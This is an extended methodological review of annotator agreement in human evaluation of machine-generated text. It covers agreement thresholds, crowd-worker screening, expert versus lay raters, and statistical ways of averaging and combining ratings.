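Researchers usually interpret a coefficient with one of two scales. On the scale Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, which is best known in medicine, values up to 0.2 are "slight" agreement, up to 0.4 "fair", up to 0.6 "moderate", up to 0.8 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". Krippendorff's stricter scale, from a 1980 textbook on content analysis, has limits of 0.67 and 0.8.

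Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, brought Krippendorff's rule into language research. Studies of dialogue then reported agreement in several incompatible ways, none of them corrected for chance, and Carletta wanted a common measure. She repeated Krippendorff's caveat that the acceptable level depends entirely on the intended use of the data, and left open whether work on dialogue could reach the levels usual in content analysis. Later users mostly applied the thresholds without these caveats. Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art". They report that Krippendorff's own description of the 0.67 boundary was "highly tentative and cautious", and that by 2004 he considered even 0.8 "a pretty low standard".

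The rule makes sense for content analysis, where it came from. An analyst there often has one person label most of the material, checks agreement on a small part, and then treats each label as a fact about its text. Carletta also reports Krippendorff's claim that when agreement on two variables is below 0.7, it is often impossible to find an association between them. Low agreement therefore matters when checking an automatic scorer text by text, but much less when comparing two systems' averages.

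In the running example, the rule is also nearly impossible to satisfy. Leniency, preferences and the residual have a combined variance of 1.10. For a coefficient of 0.67, the stories themselves would need a variance of 2.2, for a total of 3.3. Ratings spread evenly over all five points have a variance of only 2, so most ratings would have to be at the two ends of the scale. A coefficient of 0.8 would need a total of 5.5, but the maximum on a 5-point scale is 4. These figures are rough because real noise shrinks near the ends of a scale, but no amount of variety in the stories would raise such annotators' agreement comfortably above the threshold.

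Verbal labels can mislead in either direction. In the four-story example, changing one story moves agreement from "slight" to "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale. Small samples add uncertainty. In an example from *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022), alpha is 0.743, which counts as "substantial", but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.459 to 1. James recommends reporting such an interval with every coefficient. This is better than testing whether agreement exceeds chance, because almost any two attentive annotators will agree more than chance predicts.

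### Correlation as a second opinion

Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018), in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks*, object to the thresholds for a different reason. They wrote guidelines for judging questions about a paragraph of text and revised them over several rounds of trial annotation and discussion. In the final round, seven annotators judged ten questions, and agreement was still below 0.67 on every criterion, with a low of 0.11. Some of the disagreement came from inattention, but much came from differences in taste and knowledge. For example, "How many Time incarnations can a Lord have?" made sense only to annotators who knew the television series *Doctor Who*.

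They concluded that disagreement of this kind is part of language, and that guidelines strict enough to remove it would reward systems for writing bland text that can be read only one way. They suggested an upper limit for agreement as well as a lower one, because people agree most easily about very simple or plainly broken sentences. This suggestion is consistent with how alpha is calculated, although their argument doesn't depend on the calculation.

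In their 2019 survey, Amidei and colleagues called for reporting correlations alongside agreement coefficients. Agreement requires two annotators to give the same rating, while correlation requires only that their ratings rise and fall together. Their most striking example is the Flickr-8k dataset, for which three experts rated 5,822 image descriptions from 1 to 4. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, too low to meet Krippendorff's rule, but the correlation was 0.98. When the experts disagreed, the second consistently gave higher ratings than the first, and the third gave higher ratings than the second.

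This is a good argument when each annotator reads both systems' texts, because leniency cancels out. But if different people rated A's and B's stories, differences in leniency could decide the result, and a correlation would not show this.

The figure of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, though. The coefficient is Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, for which one takes every pair of texts and checks whether both annotators put them in the same order:

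$$\gamma = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

*C* is the number of pairs of texts that both annotators put in the same order, and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. Gamma ignores pairs that either annotator rated equally, which are common on a 4-point scale. Amidei and colleagues acknowledge that gamma tends to be higher than other correlations. On a yes/no scale, it can be perfect even when annotators disagree about most of the texts. If one annotator approves nine texts out of ten and another approves only one of those nine, they agree on just two texts, but gamma is 1 because no pair is in opposite orders. Amidei and colleagues found a perfect gamma among three native speakers who judged the fluency of ten questions on a yes/no scale. For the same reason, that result is weak evidence of a shared standard.

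In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025), two people rated 300 machine-written continuations on a 5-point scale. Weighted kappa was 0.32 and Spearman's rank correlation was 0.52. The gap suggests that some of the disagreement arose because the two used the scale differently, but a good deal remains. Correlation also falls, along with alpha, when the texts are very similar, because there is little real difference for annotators to detect.

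Annotators can also agree on a ranking that is wrong. Artstein and Poesio observe of agreement in general that two witnesses with the same prejudice will give the same account. If all three annotators in the running example tend to rate longer stories higher regardless of quality, both alpha and the correlations will rise, and the system that writes longer stories will get the higher ratings.

Correlation can also miss an annotator's preference for one system, which matters more for small teams. Adding a constant to one person's ratings doesn't change their correlation with another person's, and a preference for system B adds a constant to that annotator's ratings of B's stories only. The preference therefore doesn't affect the correlation between two annotators' ratings of B's stories, or between their B-minus-A differences across prompts, but it does raise B's average lead. Alpha over all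 the texts includes the preference, but it accounts for only 0.03 of a total variance of 1.40, which is too small to notice. To find it, a team has to calculate each annotator's average lead for B separately and check whether the three leads are similar.

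## Experiments on annotators and tasks

An agreement coefficient doesn't show why annotators disagree. They may have skimmed the text, lack the skill to judge it, understand the question differently, be more or less lenient, or simply like different things. Researchers can look for the cause by keeping the texts the same and changing who judges them, or how. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of work on disagreement, groups causes by whether they lie in the texts, the task or the annotators. It also separates random from systematic variation, which matters to a team thinking of collecting more judgements, because these tend to cancel out only random errors.

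### Crowd workers and teachers in the GPT-2 period

In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) ran a detailed set of experiments with 200 writing prompts from an online forum, each with a story by a forum user. They generated stories for the same prompts with GPT-2, a 2019 language model that was typical of story-writing systems at the time, and cut every story to at most 150 words. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, rated each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. Each experiment used new workers.

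Mechanical Turk lets researchers restrict a task to workers with a high approval rate, with many completed tasks, or in certain countries. Karpinska and her colleagues added these filters one at a time, using only the human-written stories, and then repeated the strictest version on two more days. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each run.

| Workers | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
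|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Approval rate above 90% | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Also at least 1,000 approved tasks | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Also in an English-speaking country, day 1 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Same filters, day 2 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| Same filters, day 3 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

Filtering workers by approval rate and experience made little difference, probably because clients rarely reject work and nearly everyone has a high approval rate. Adding the country filter raised all four coefficients, but running the task on a different day changed them more than any filter did, so one run per filter is weak evidence. The mean ratings are stronger evidence for the country filter. Workers from countries where English is not the main language rated the coherence of the human stories 3.45 on average, while the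 three groups from English-speaking countries gave averages between 3.92 and 4.11.

Many workers rated the stories too quickly to have read them properly. Mechanical Turk's own timer overstates working time because people open several tasks at once, so the team measured the gaps between each worker's submissions instead. One worker with a recorded average of 360 seconds per story had actually averaged 22, with a median of 13. Dropping everyone with a median below 40 seconds removed 42% of the ratings on average, and between 20% and 72% in individual experiments. On day 2 this raised the mean coherence rating from 3.92 to 4.33.

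New workers then rated only GPT-2's stories. Another group next saw the human and the GPT-2 story for each prompt together and rated both. Finally, three English teachers rated all 200 human stories and, a week later, 200 stories by GPT-2. The next table shows how much higher the human stories were rated. It leaves out grammar, on which neither the teachers nor the workers with these filters found a clear difference.

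| Raters | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, separate groups, day 1 | 0.29 | 0.27 | −0.05 |
| Workers, separate groups, day 2 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Workers, separate groups, day 3 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Workers, both stories together | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Teachers | 0.65 | 1.28 | 0.73 |

When separate groups rated the human and generated stories, the result depended on the day. The human stories scored significantly higher on coherence and relevance on day 1, on relevance and likability on day 2, and only on coherence on day 3. The p-values make these differences look more certain than they are, because they were calculated as if all 600 ratings of each kind of story were independent, although a very small number of workers had rated over half of the stories.

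The teachers saw a much larger difference between the two kinds of story, but they hardly agreed with each other about individual stories. Their alphas for coherence were 0.14 on the human stories and 0.17 on GPT-2's, and for likability both were slightly negative. Their highest alpha was 0.54, for the relevance of GPT-2's stories, perhaps because some of these stories kept to the prompt while others abandoned it. Alpha was calculated separately for each kind of story, which narrows the range of quality, but this isn't the main reason for the low values. By a rough calculation from the published standard deviations, pooling all 400 stories would raise the teachers' alpha for coherence only to about 0.23. Three other teachers, hired through a freelancing site, also rated the human stories higher on all three criteria, with alphas from 0.01 to 0.49.

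Changing the raters from workers to teachers therefore changed the comparison between systems more than it raised agreement. Karpinska and her colleagues recommend experts wherever possible. By their figures, 200 stories cost $187.50 to rate with teachers and $144 on Mechanical Turk, so cost is no great obstacle. But the teachers differed from the workers in more than expertise. The same three teachers rated both kinds of story, so their leniency cancelled out of the comparison, while in the first three rows of the table different workers rated each kind. When workers also rated both, the gaps between the two kinds were about two-thirds as large as the teachers', although the workers' alphas were still no higher than 0.20. Much of the apparent advantage of experts may therefore come from the design. The teachers read all the human stories first, however, so any change in their strictness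 over the week would look like a difference between the systems.

### Experts and general readers with newer models

Now that language models write much better than GPT-2 did, experts and other readers can differ on whether they prefer human or model text. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared short excerpts in the style of 50 well-known authors. Writers from leading American creative-writing programmes wrote half of the excerpts, and three language models from 2024 wrote the rest. For each of 150 pairs, three of the writers and 19 college-educated general readers chose the better-written excerpt without knowing which was human. The writers never judged their own work.

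The reported odds ratios imply that the writers chose the machine's excerpt about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.41 among the writers and 0.08 among the general readers. The general readers could have had a preference despite such a low kappa. If each had independently chosen the machine's excerpt with a probability of 57% on every pair, kappa would be about zero, but their 2,850 judgements would still show the preference.

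In this experiment, expertise reversed the result and raised agreement. The second half of the experiment counts against the explanation that the writers all recognised, and disliked, typical machine prose. The team trained one model further on the complete works of 30 of the authors, and AI-detection software then flagged only 3% of its excerpts. Both groups now preferred the model's excerpts for writing quality, choosing them 58% and 70% of the time, and kappa among the writers rose to 0.67. The writers may still have agreed partly because of similar training, since all 28 came from the same kind of programme. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports nearly the same kappas for the same numbers of pairs, so it appears to be a further analysis of this experiment rather than independent confirmation.

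Earlier studies conflicted in a similar way. According to *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), studies with average readers tended to find a preference for AI writing, and studies with literary experts tended to find a preference for human writing. The researchers grouped readers by the text features that mattered to them, and one group, mostly lay readers, valued readability and a varied vocabulary. Such readers may be better annotators than experts for a team that writes for the general public, even if they agree less with one another.

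Agreement among experts varies a lot. For *RAVEL* (2026), writing experts scored texts by nine language models, with two experts per text, and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. Each expert scored all nine texts for a prompt, which makes comparison easier, and nine models probably differ more in quality than two close competitors. But in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three specialists made 1,050 judgements each, and the researchers argued against treating expert ratings as the correct answers because they considered the specialists' disagreements reasonable.

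### Selecting workers who agree

If careless workers lower agreement, a team can try to screen them out before the study. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, tested 200 Mechanical Turk workers with approval rates of at least 99%. The workers learned six yes/no criteria for summaries and applied them to three examples, which were marked against the researchers' answers. In this test, 62 workers failed to follow a highlighted instruction included to check their attention. Only 26 did well enough on the examples to continue to a second trial. This trial involved rating 40 summaries, about an hour's work, and 12 workers finished it.

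These 12 could then judge how much information new summaries shared with a reference summary. The eight who completed the task had an alpha of 0.53, compared with 0.08 among 276 unscreened workers. Discarding unscreened workers who had gone too fast or done fewer than three tasks barely changed their alpha, so the screening must have done more than remove hasty workers.

Agreement among the screened workers could reflect accuracy or a similar way of misjudging. On a sample of 50 questions, their median scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with those of experts, but the 95% confidence interval, from −0.61 to 0.65, is far too wide to show which it was. Scores from workers recruited through the company CloudResearch correlated about as weakly with the experts' scores, at 0.08, but significantly with those of the screened workers. Selection that favoured a shared lay reading of the task would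 produce this pattern. Scores from the language model GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts' scores, so the experts' standard was not purely private.

How a team selects its workers affects the risk of conformity. Workers do well on the examples in the first trial by matching the researchers, so the examples measure accuracy only if the researchers are right. Zhang, Mille and colleagues also tried MACE, a statistical method that estimates each worker's competence from the ratings alone. Because it has no correct answers to compare against, it can give a perceptive worker who disagrees with the others the same low score as a careless one. At its strictest setting, alpha rose to 0.75, but only 18 of the 30 items still had any ratings. A safer check would be to include texts with a known fault, such as a summary with one altered fact, and select the workers who find it.

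Unscreened crowd workers also tend to agree poorly with more experienced annotators. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared new labels from crowd workers and language models with those of the original human coders, using 20 texts from each of 14 published studies. The mean alpha was 0.20 for crowd workers and 0.33 for language models.

Some workers may let a language model do the task for them. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise scientific abstracts, and estimated from keystrokes and the wording of the summaries that 33% to 46% had used a model. In a follow-up by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*), the estimate was about 30%, and it fell by half when the researchers asked workers not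 to use models and made copying harder. Both experiments involved writing and took place when these models were less common than they are now. Model use in rating tasks may be higher or lower, but it is harder to detect because a rating contains no wording to analyse. It might even raise alpha, since workers who consult the same model will tend to give the same answers.

### Criteria and instructions

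Careful experts can disagree because they understand a criterion differently. Comparing criteria within one study can show this, since the annotators and texts stay the same. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) evaluates 240 texts that four systems generated from structured data, such as weather forecasts and hockey results. Three researchers from the project marked every error and assigned it to one of four types. For each type, the table gives alpha for the number of errors per text, alpha for each system's average number of errors, and the number of texts in which GPT-5.1, one of the project's automatic judges, found an error of that type.

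| Type of error | Alpha, single texts | Alpha, system averages | Texts with this error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect fact | 0.55 | 0.81 | 93 |
| Not checkable against the data | 0.53 | 0.50 | 57 |
| Misleading | 0.03 | −0.07 | 32 |
| Other | 0.71 | 0.87 | 40 |

The annotators' averages for incorrect facts agree better than their counts for single texts, as one would expect if random slips cancel out over many texts. Averaging did not improve agreement on misleading statements. Their rarity can't be the main reason, because "other" errors were nearly as rare and had the highest agreement on single texts. The automatic judges also had trouble with this category, and in the weather texts GPT-5.1 marked seven misleading passages while Gemini 2.5 Pro marked 57. Whether a true statement misleads depends on what a reader would infer from it, and the three annotators probably had different readers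 in mind.

Low agreement on a criterion can come from annotators' mistakes as well as from subjectivity. In *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), a study of Hindi texts, alpha was 0.78 for factual accuracy, while Fleiss' kappa was 0.72 for fluency and 0.54 for whether a human or a machine had written the text. The last question has a right answer, so when two annotators disagree, one of them is wrong.

Incomplete instructions can also cause disagreement about something that sounds objective. In *A Human Evaluation of AMR-to-English Generation Systems*, Manning, Wein and Schneider (2020) asked trained annotators to check whether sentences added information that was absent from a diagram of the intended meaning. Kappa between pairs of annotators averaged 0.35 and ranged from −0.02 to 0.64. The diagrams never specify tense, so the researchers expected annotators to accept any tense, but at least one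 sometimes marked a past or future tense as added information. One more sentence in the instructions would have prevented this. The same annotators agreed better when they rated how accurately each sentence expressed the meaning on a general 0–100 scale, with an average correlation of 0.65, so a more specific question is not always more reliable.

To improve a criterion, a team needs to know what annotators were reacting to. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) describes a study in which people labelled the kinds of evaluation in whole sentences. The researchers couldn't tell afterwards which words had prompted each label, and their guidelines didn't specify whether implied evaluations counted. The paper recommends asking annotators to mark the exact expression, which would at least show whether two people who chose different labels were looking at the same words.

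### One text at a time or two

The story experiments suggested that seeing two texts together helps, but different workers took part in each version. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same three professional translators judge each translation in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and choosing the better of two. For each method, they calculated alpha on which translation was rated better.

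For Chinese to English, alpha was 0.22 with single translations, 0.25 with errors marked side by side and 0.24 with a simple choice. For English to German, the values were 0.23, 0.36 and 0.24. The gains are modest, and the researchers had chosen the systems to be close in quality. The Chinese to English figures leave out 157 of the 377 passages because one annotator was an outlier.

Side-by-side presentation had a much larger effect on how consistently each translator marked errors. When two translations contained the same error, a translator who saw them separately often marked it in one and missed it in the other, which creates a false difference between the systems. Showing the translations side by side raised the proportion of shared errors marked in the same place in both from 27% to 68% for Chinese to English, and from 45% to 79% for English to German. This gain in consistency matters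 more to a comparison of systems than the small change in alpha, although a translator who marks consistently could also be repeating the same mistake.

### The same annotator twice

Having annotators judge the same texts twice can also help reveal carelessness. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two chatbot answers on a 5-point scale and saw some pairs again much later in reverse order. They repeated the exact rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. With so few repeats, the true rate for overall similarity could be from about 47% to 82%.

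How well annotators agree with their own earlier ratings depends heavily on the criterion. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), an Italian and a German expert judged descriptions of film scenes for blind viewers, rating some of them twice. Kappa between their first and second ratings was 0.72 and 0.80 for overall quality, and between 0.56 and 0.74 for unidiomatic or ungrammatical wording. But it was only 0.04 for a "contextual gap", where the description left out something a listener needed. If annotators can't reproduce their own answers, disagreement between them doesn't reflect a difference in stable standards. The category needs a better definition, unless it was so rare that a few changed labels account for the low kappa.

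Karpinska and her colleagues asked two of their teachers to discuss 60 ratings on which the two had disagreed most. Before the discussion, the teachers rated the stories again without seeing their earlier scores. About 20% of the disagreements were honest mistakes, though the main text and the appendix define this figure slightly differently. The teachers then discussed the stories on which they still disagreed and reached a consensus on 80% of them. Sometimes one teacher had missed a reference that the other knew. In another case, one had marked down slang as ungrammatical, while the other accepted it because it suited the prompt. The remaining differences were mostly in how strictly the teachers rated.

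This suggests that most of the disagreement could be resolved, but the procedure made that result more likely. The team left out likability because it was too subjective, and two people who discuss a story face to face may give way to each other. The most extreme disagreements are also the most likely to include an accidental error, so they would shrink on a second rating even without discussion.

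### Why people prefer different answers

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two large collections of paired chatbot answers, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with three to five annotators per pair. Annotators took opposite sides on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting cases where everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. Differences in leniency can't explain these disagreements, because the annotators were comparing the same two texts.

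Three of the researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes, often several for one pair. The most common was the length of the answers, in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Formatting, such as lists and headings, contributed in 20% and 32%. In about a fifth of the pairs the prompt was vague. For example, when one user told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server, one answer described what such a server does and the other responded as if it were the server. Outright errors in an answer contributed in 14% and 24%.

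Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from personal preference rather than annotators' mistakes. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) extends this view to experts, treating their disagreement as something to study rather than a flaw in the data. Personal preference is a plausible explanation for open-ended requests, but the evidence is indirect, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues inferred the causes from the answers without asking the annotators. Since most pairs of answers differ in length or format, someone who clicked at random could easily appear to prefer short answers. Showing annotators the same pairs again after a few weeks would be a better test, because a real preference should recur.

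### Which disagreements more judgements reduce

Occasional slips are the easiest errors to deal with. If an annotator is as likely to rate a text too high as too low, the errors will cancel out as more judgements are collected, whether of the same text or of others. An annotator's liking for a particular story also tends to average out, unless it reflects a general liking for one system.

Habitual inattention is more harmful because it shrinks the difference between systems as well as adding noise. Suppose that 40% of the ratings in the running example came from people who clicked without reading. On average they would give A and B the same score, so B's expected lead would fall from 0.2 to 0.12 points, and a study of the same size would be less likely to detect it. Collecting more ratings from the same mix of people would make the estimate more precise, but the expected lead would still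 be 0.12 points.

For the remaining causes, it matters whether the additional judgements come from the same people or from new ones.

| Cause | More texts, same annotators | More annotators | A more direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency, when different people rate each system | No help | Helps | Have each person rate both systems |
| Personal preference for one system | No help | Helps | None, if the preference is genuine |
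| Different readings of a criterion | No help | Averages over the readings | Define the criterion and test the definition |
| A misjudgement that most annotators share | No help | No help | Recruit people with the relevant skill |

Even when more annotators help, they only bring the result closer to the average opinion of the population they were recruited from. That average can hide a split, such as half of the readers wanting short answers and half wanting long ones. It also can't replace the opinion of a different population. If Chakrabarty and colleagues had added thousands of general readers to their first comparison, they would have become more certain that such readers slightly preferred the machine-written excerpts, but the trained writers would still have chosen the human-written ones about three times out of four.

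## Averaging repeated judgements

Random errors shrink when a team averages several judgements of the same story, and a short calculation gives the size of the benefit.

### Why the error shrinks

Let *T* be the average rating that a story would get from everyone in the population the annotators come from, and let *e* be the amount by which one annotator's rating departs from it. Suppose these departures are independent and have the same variance, σ²ₑ. The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances, and dividing a sum by *K* divides its variance by *K*². The average of *K* judgements therefore has an error variance of

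$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{e_1+\dots+e_K}{K}\right)=\frac{K\sigma_e^2}{K^2}=\frac{\sigma_e^2}{K}$$

The typical error is the square root of this, so it takes four judgements to halve it.

Averaging does not change the variance between the stories themselves, σ²_T. The reliability of the average is therefore

$$\rho_K=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_e^2/K}=\frac{K\rho_1}{1+(K-1)\rho_1}$$

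where ρ₁ is the reliability of a single judgement. The expression on the right is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910.

In the running example, the variance between stories is 0.30 and the error variance of one judgement is 1.10. The last column of the table gives the probability that the averages rank two randomly chosen stories correctly, assuming that quality and errors are both normally distributed.

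| Judgements per story | Ratings for 200 stories | Typical error (points) | Reliability | Right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1.05 | 0.21 | 65% |
| 3 | 600 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 73% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 77% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 83% |
| 15 | 3,000 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 85% |

Averaging three judgements is clearly better than using one, but the scores of individual stories are still unreliable. The typical error of a three-judgement average is 0.61, larger than the standard deviation between stories of 0.55. If another three people rated the same stories, the two sets of averages would have an expected correlation of only 0.45. Reaching a reliability of 0.9 would take 33 judgements per story.

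These figures assume that different people rate each story, so differences in leniency add to the error. If the same three people read all 200 stories, their leniency shifts every story's average equally, and the reliability for ranking the stories is 0.52.

Some real panels are close to this example. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 language-model answers to invented messages about mental health. Over all eight criteria, reliability was 0.27 for one psychiatrist and 0.53 for the average of three, as the formula predicts. On single criteria, the reliability of the average ranged from 0.22 to 0.56. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four people scored written proposals from teams, and reliability rose from 0.17 for one rater to 0.44 for the average of four.

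### A direct test on word pairs

The formula depends on assumptions about errors, but a team can check its prediction by having a second panel judge the same items. Wong and Paritosh (2022) did this in *k-Rater Reliability* with WordSim-353, a dataset for testing whether programs can tell how similar two words are in meaning. In the original study, 13 people rated all 353 word pairs from 1 to 10. Later researchers have used only each pair's average rating.

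Wong and Paritosh ran the study twice more on Mechanical Turk with the original instructions, collecting 13 ratings per pair each time. The main change was to limit how many pairs one worker could rate, which spread the work over more people. For every *k* from 1 to 13, they drew *k* ratings per pair from each new dataset, averaged them, and calculated Krippendorff's alpha between the two sets of averages.

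Alpha was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13 ratings. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts 0.946 from the single-rating figure, and Wong and Paritosh found that its predictions stayed close to the measured values even when they used only two ratings per pair. For the original dataset, the intraclass correlation was 0.590 for a single rating and 0.950 for the average.

Wong and Paritosh recommend that papers report the reliability of both a single rating and the average. The first describes the labelling process, and a low value may reveal unclear instructions or a difficult task. The second describes the data that readers will use. If a paper averages 13 ratings but reports only the single-rating reliability of 0.574, its data look much less reliable than they are, and readers may dismiss a usable dataset on a subjective topic. If it reports only the average's reliability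 of 0.940, readers can't see how much the individuals disagreed. The formula implies that any team can get a high value for the average by hiring enough people, provided that they agree at least slightly. Wong and Paritosh therefore leave open whether the usual thresholds for agreement should apply to averages.

Their data are word pairs, not generated text, and single ratings of them were far more reliable than single ratings of the stories in the running example. Three ratings per pair would give a reliability of 0.80, which would take 15 ratings per story. Word pairs are probably easier to rate reliably because they range from unrelated words to near synonyms, while stories from two competent systems may differ much less. Both new panels also came from the same website, so their high agreement doesn't rule out a bias that the site's workers share.

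### Other ways to combine ratings

The mean is not the only way to combine ratings. Suppose that three annotators rate the two stories for one prompt as follows.

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Mean | Median | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's story | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.67 | 3 | 3 |
| B's story | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.00 | 4 | 4 |

A is ahead by 0.67 of a point on the mean, but B is ahead by a full point on the median and the majority vote, because two annotators slightly preferred B's story and the third much preferred A's. If the third annotator clicked on the wrong story, the median and majority vote are better measures because they ignore the extreme ratings. But the third annotator may have been the only one to notice that B's lighthouse keeper dies on the first page and returns on the second. It's impossible to tell from the ratings which of these happened, but a written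 comment could make it clear.

The median is less affected by wild ratings than the mean, but it loses some precision. If errors follow a bell curve, the median of three ratings has about 35% more error variance than their mean, which makes it only slightly more precise than the mean of two. Choosing between the median and the mean can also noticeably change a published result. In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared experts' ratings with repeated ratings by the language model Claude 3 Sonnet on SummEval, a dataset of 1,600 machine-written summaries that three experts rated from 1 to 5. For relevance, the correlation was 0.39 when they compared medians and 0.48 when they compared means.

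Majority voting suits labels with no natural order, which can't be averaged. It can work well when there is a right answer. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025), readers guessed how writers had rated their own emotional experiences, and taking the majority of five guesses cut the typical error from 1.57 to 0.99. Using confidence ratings to break ties raised the error slightly, to 1.06.

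When comparing systems, however, a majority vote can hide faults that only some readers notice. Suppose that 30% of A's stories have an obvious plot hole that every reader notices and the rest have none, while every one of B's stories has a subtle one that 40% of readers notice. The average reader finds a fault in 30% of A's stories and 40% of B's. With three annotators per story, a majority would flag 30% of A's stories and about 35% of B's. With 15, a majority would still flag 30% of A's but only 21% of B's, so B would now look better. The expected mean is the same for any number of annotators.

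Standardization adjusts for differences in how people use the scale. The team subtracts each annotator's average from their ratings, divides the result by the standard deviation of those ratings, and then averages across annotators. The four raters in *Too Late to Prune* gave average scores from 3.05 to 5.36, which brought alpha close to zero even though their scores for the teams correlated at 0.35 to 0.55. Subtracting each rater's average would remove that difference in severity, but it would not change B's lead in the running example, where leniency already cancels out. Dividing by the standard deviation does change the lead, because it gives more weight to people who use only a small part of the scale.

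Standardizing each annotator's scores is a serious mistake if a different group of people rates each system. Every annotator's scores would then average zero, and so would both systems' scores, however much better one of them was. The method is also unstable when each person rates only ten stories, because ten ratings give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. An annotator who gives every story a 4 has a standard deviation of zero, so the calculation would divide by zero.

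### Weighting annotators by accuracy

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a more ambitious method, which assumes that each text has one true label and that each annotator has a fixed probability of reporting each label when a given label is true. An annotator's probabilities form a table called a confusion matrix, which can represent a strict annotator, a lenient one or one who guesses. The algorithm starts from provisional labels, such as the majority votes, and uses them to estimate each annotator's matrix. It then uses the matrices to estimate the probability of each label for each text, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

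Suppose that one annotator is right 95% of the time about whether a story is coherent and two others are right 60% of the time. The accurate annotator calls a story incoherent and the other two call it coherent. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the story is incoherent are

$$\frac{0.95}{0.05}\times\left(\frac{0.40}{0.60}\right)^2\approx 8.4$$

or a probability of about 89%, although a majority vote would record "coherent".

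Dawid and Skene's model works well when each item has a true label and there is enough data to learn which annotators are accurate. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it with simulated annotators who sorted products into categories. The model recovered the right category six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting, and about three points more often when no annotator was deliberately unhelpful. A simpler rule, with one weight per annotator, did little better than majority voting when each item had three votes. It scored each annotator against a consensus that included their own vote as one of the three, so even bad annotators appeared fairly accurate.

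Story quality is usually a matter of degree, so it doesn't fit a model that assumes one true label per text. According to *AGORA* (2026), a mathematical analysis of panels of language-model judges, such a model has the wrong form for this kind of judgement, and more data may not make it more accurate than a plain mean. Like MACE, the model can also give a low weight to a perceptive annotator who disagrees with the others.

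In *STABLEVAL* (2026), Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues adapted this approach to compare systems. Their method keeps the probability of each label instead of choosing the most likely one, so a text with a 60% chance of being correct adds 0.6 to its system's score. They wanted rankings that would change little if some annotators were absent.

On the MT-Bench data, with 65 annotators and about seven judgements per answer, the method gave the most stable rankings. When Bonagiri and colleagues repeatedly left out some of the annotators, a model's rank varied with an average standard deviation of 0.20, compared with 0.26 for majority voting. With all the annotators included, the two methods ranked the six models identically. On a medical dataset with only two annotators, the new method was less stable than majority voting (0.59 against 0.50).

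Bonagiri and colleagues describe their method as consistently more accurate than majority voting, but it was less accurate in their simulations with three labels per item. The mean squared error of the systems' scores was 0.0057 for the new method, 0.0048 for majority voting and 0.0036 for Dawid and Skene's model. The new method became more accurate than majority voting only with five labels. Bonagiri and colleagues did not test a plain mean, which also avoids abrupt changes when one vote tips a majority. There is therefore little reason to prefer these models to the mean for a study with three ratings per text on a 5-point scale.

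### What averaging leaves in place

The calculation at the start of this section divides only the variance of independent errors by *K*. Averaging does not reduce a bias that annotators share. Suppose that 0.10 of the 0.30 variance between stories comes from a general liking for long stories, whatever their quality. The reliability of three judgements is still 0.45, and it approaches 1 as the team adds annotators. But a third of the variance between stories reflects this preference for length, so the correlation between the averages and quality cannot exceed 0.82, the square root of two-thirds.

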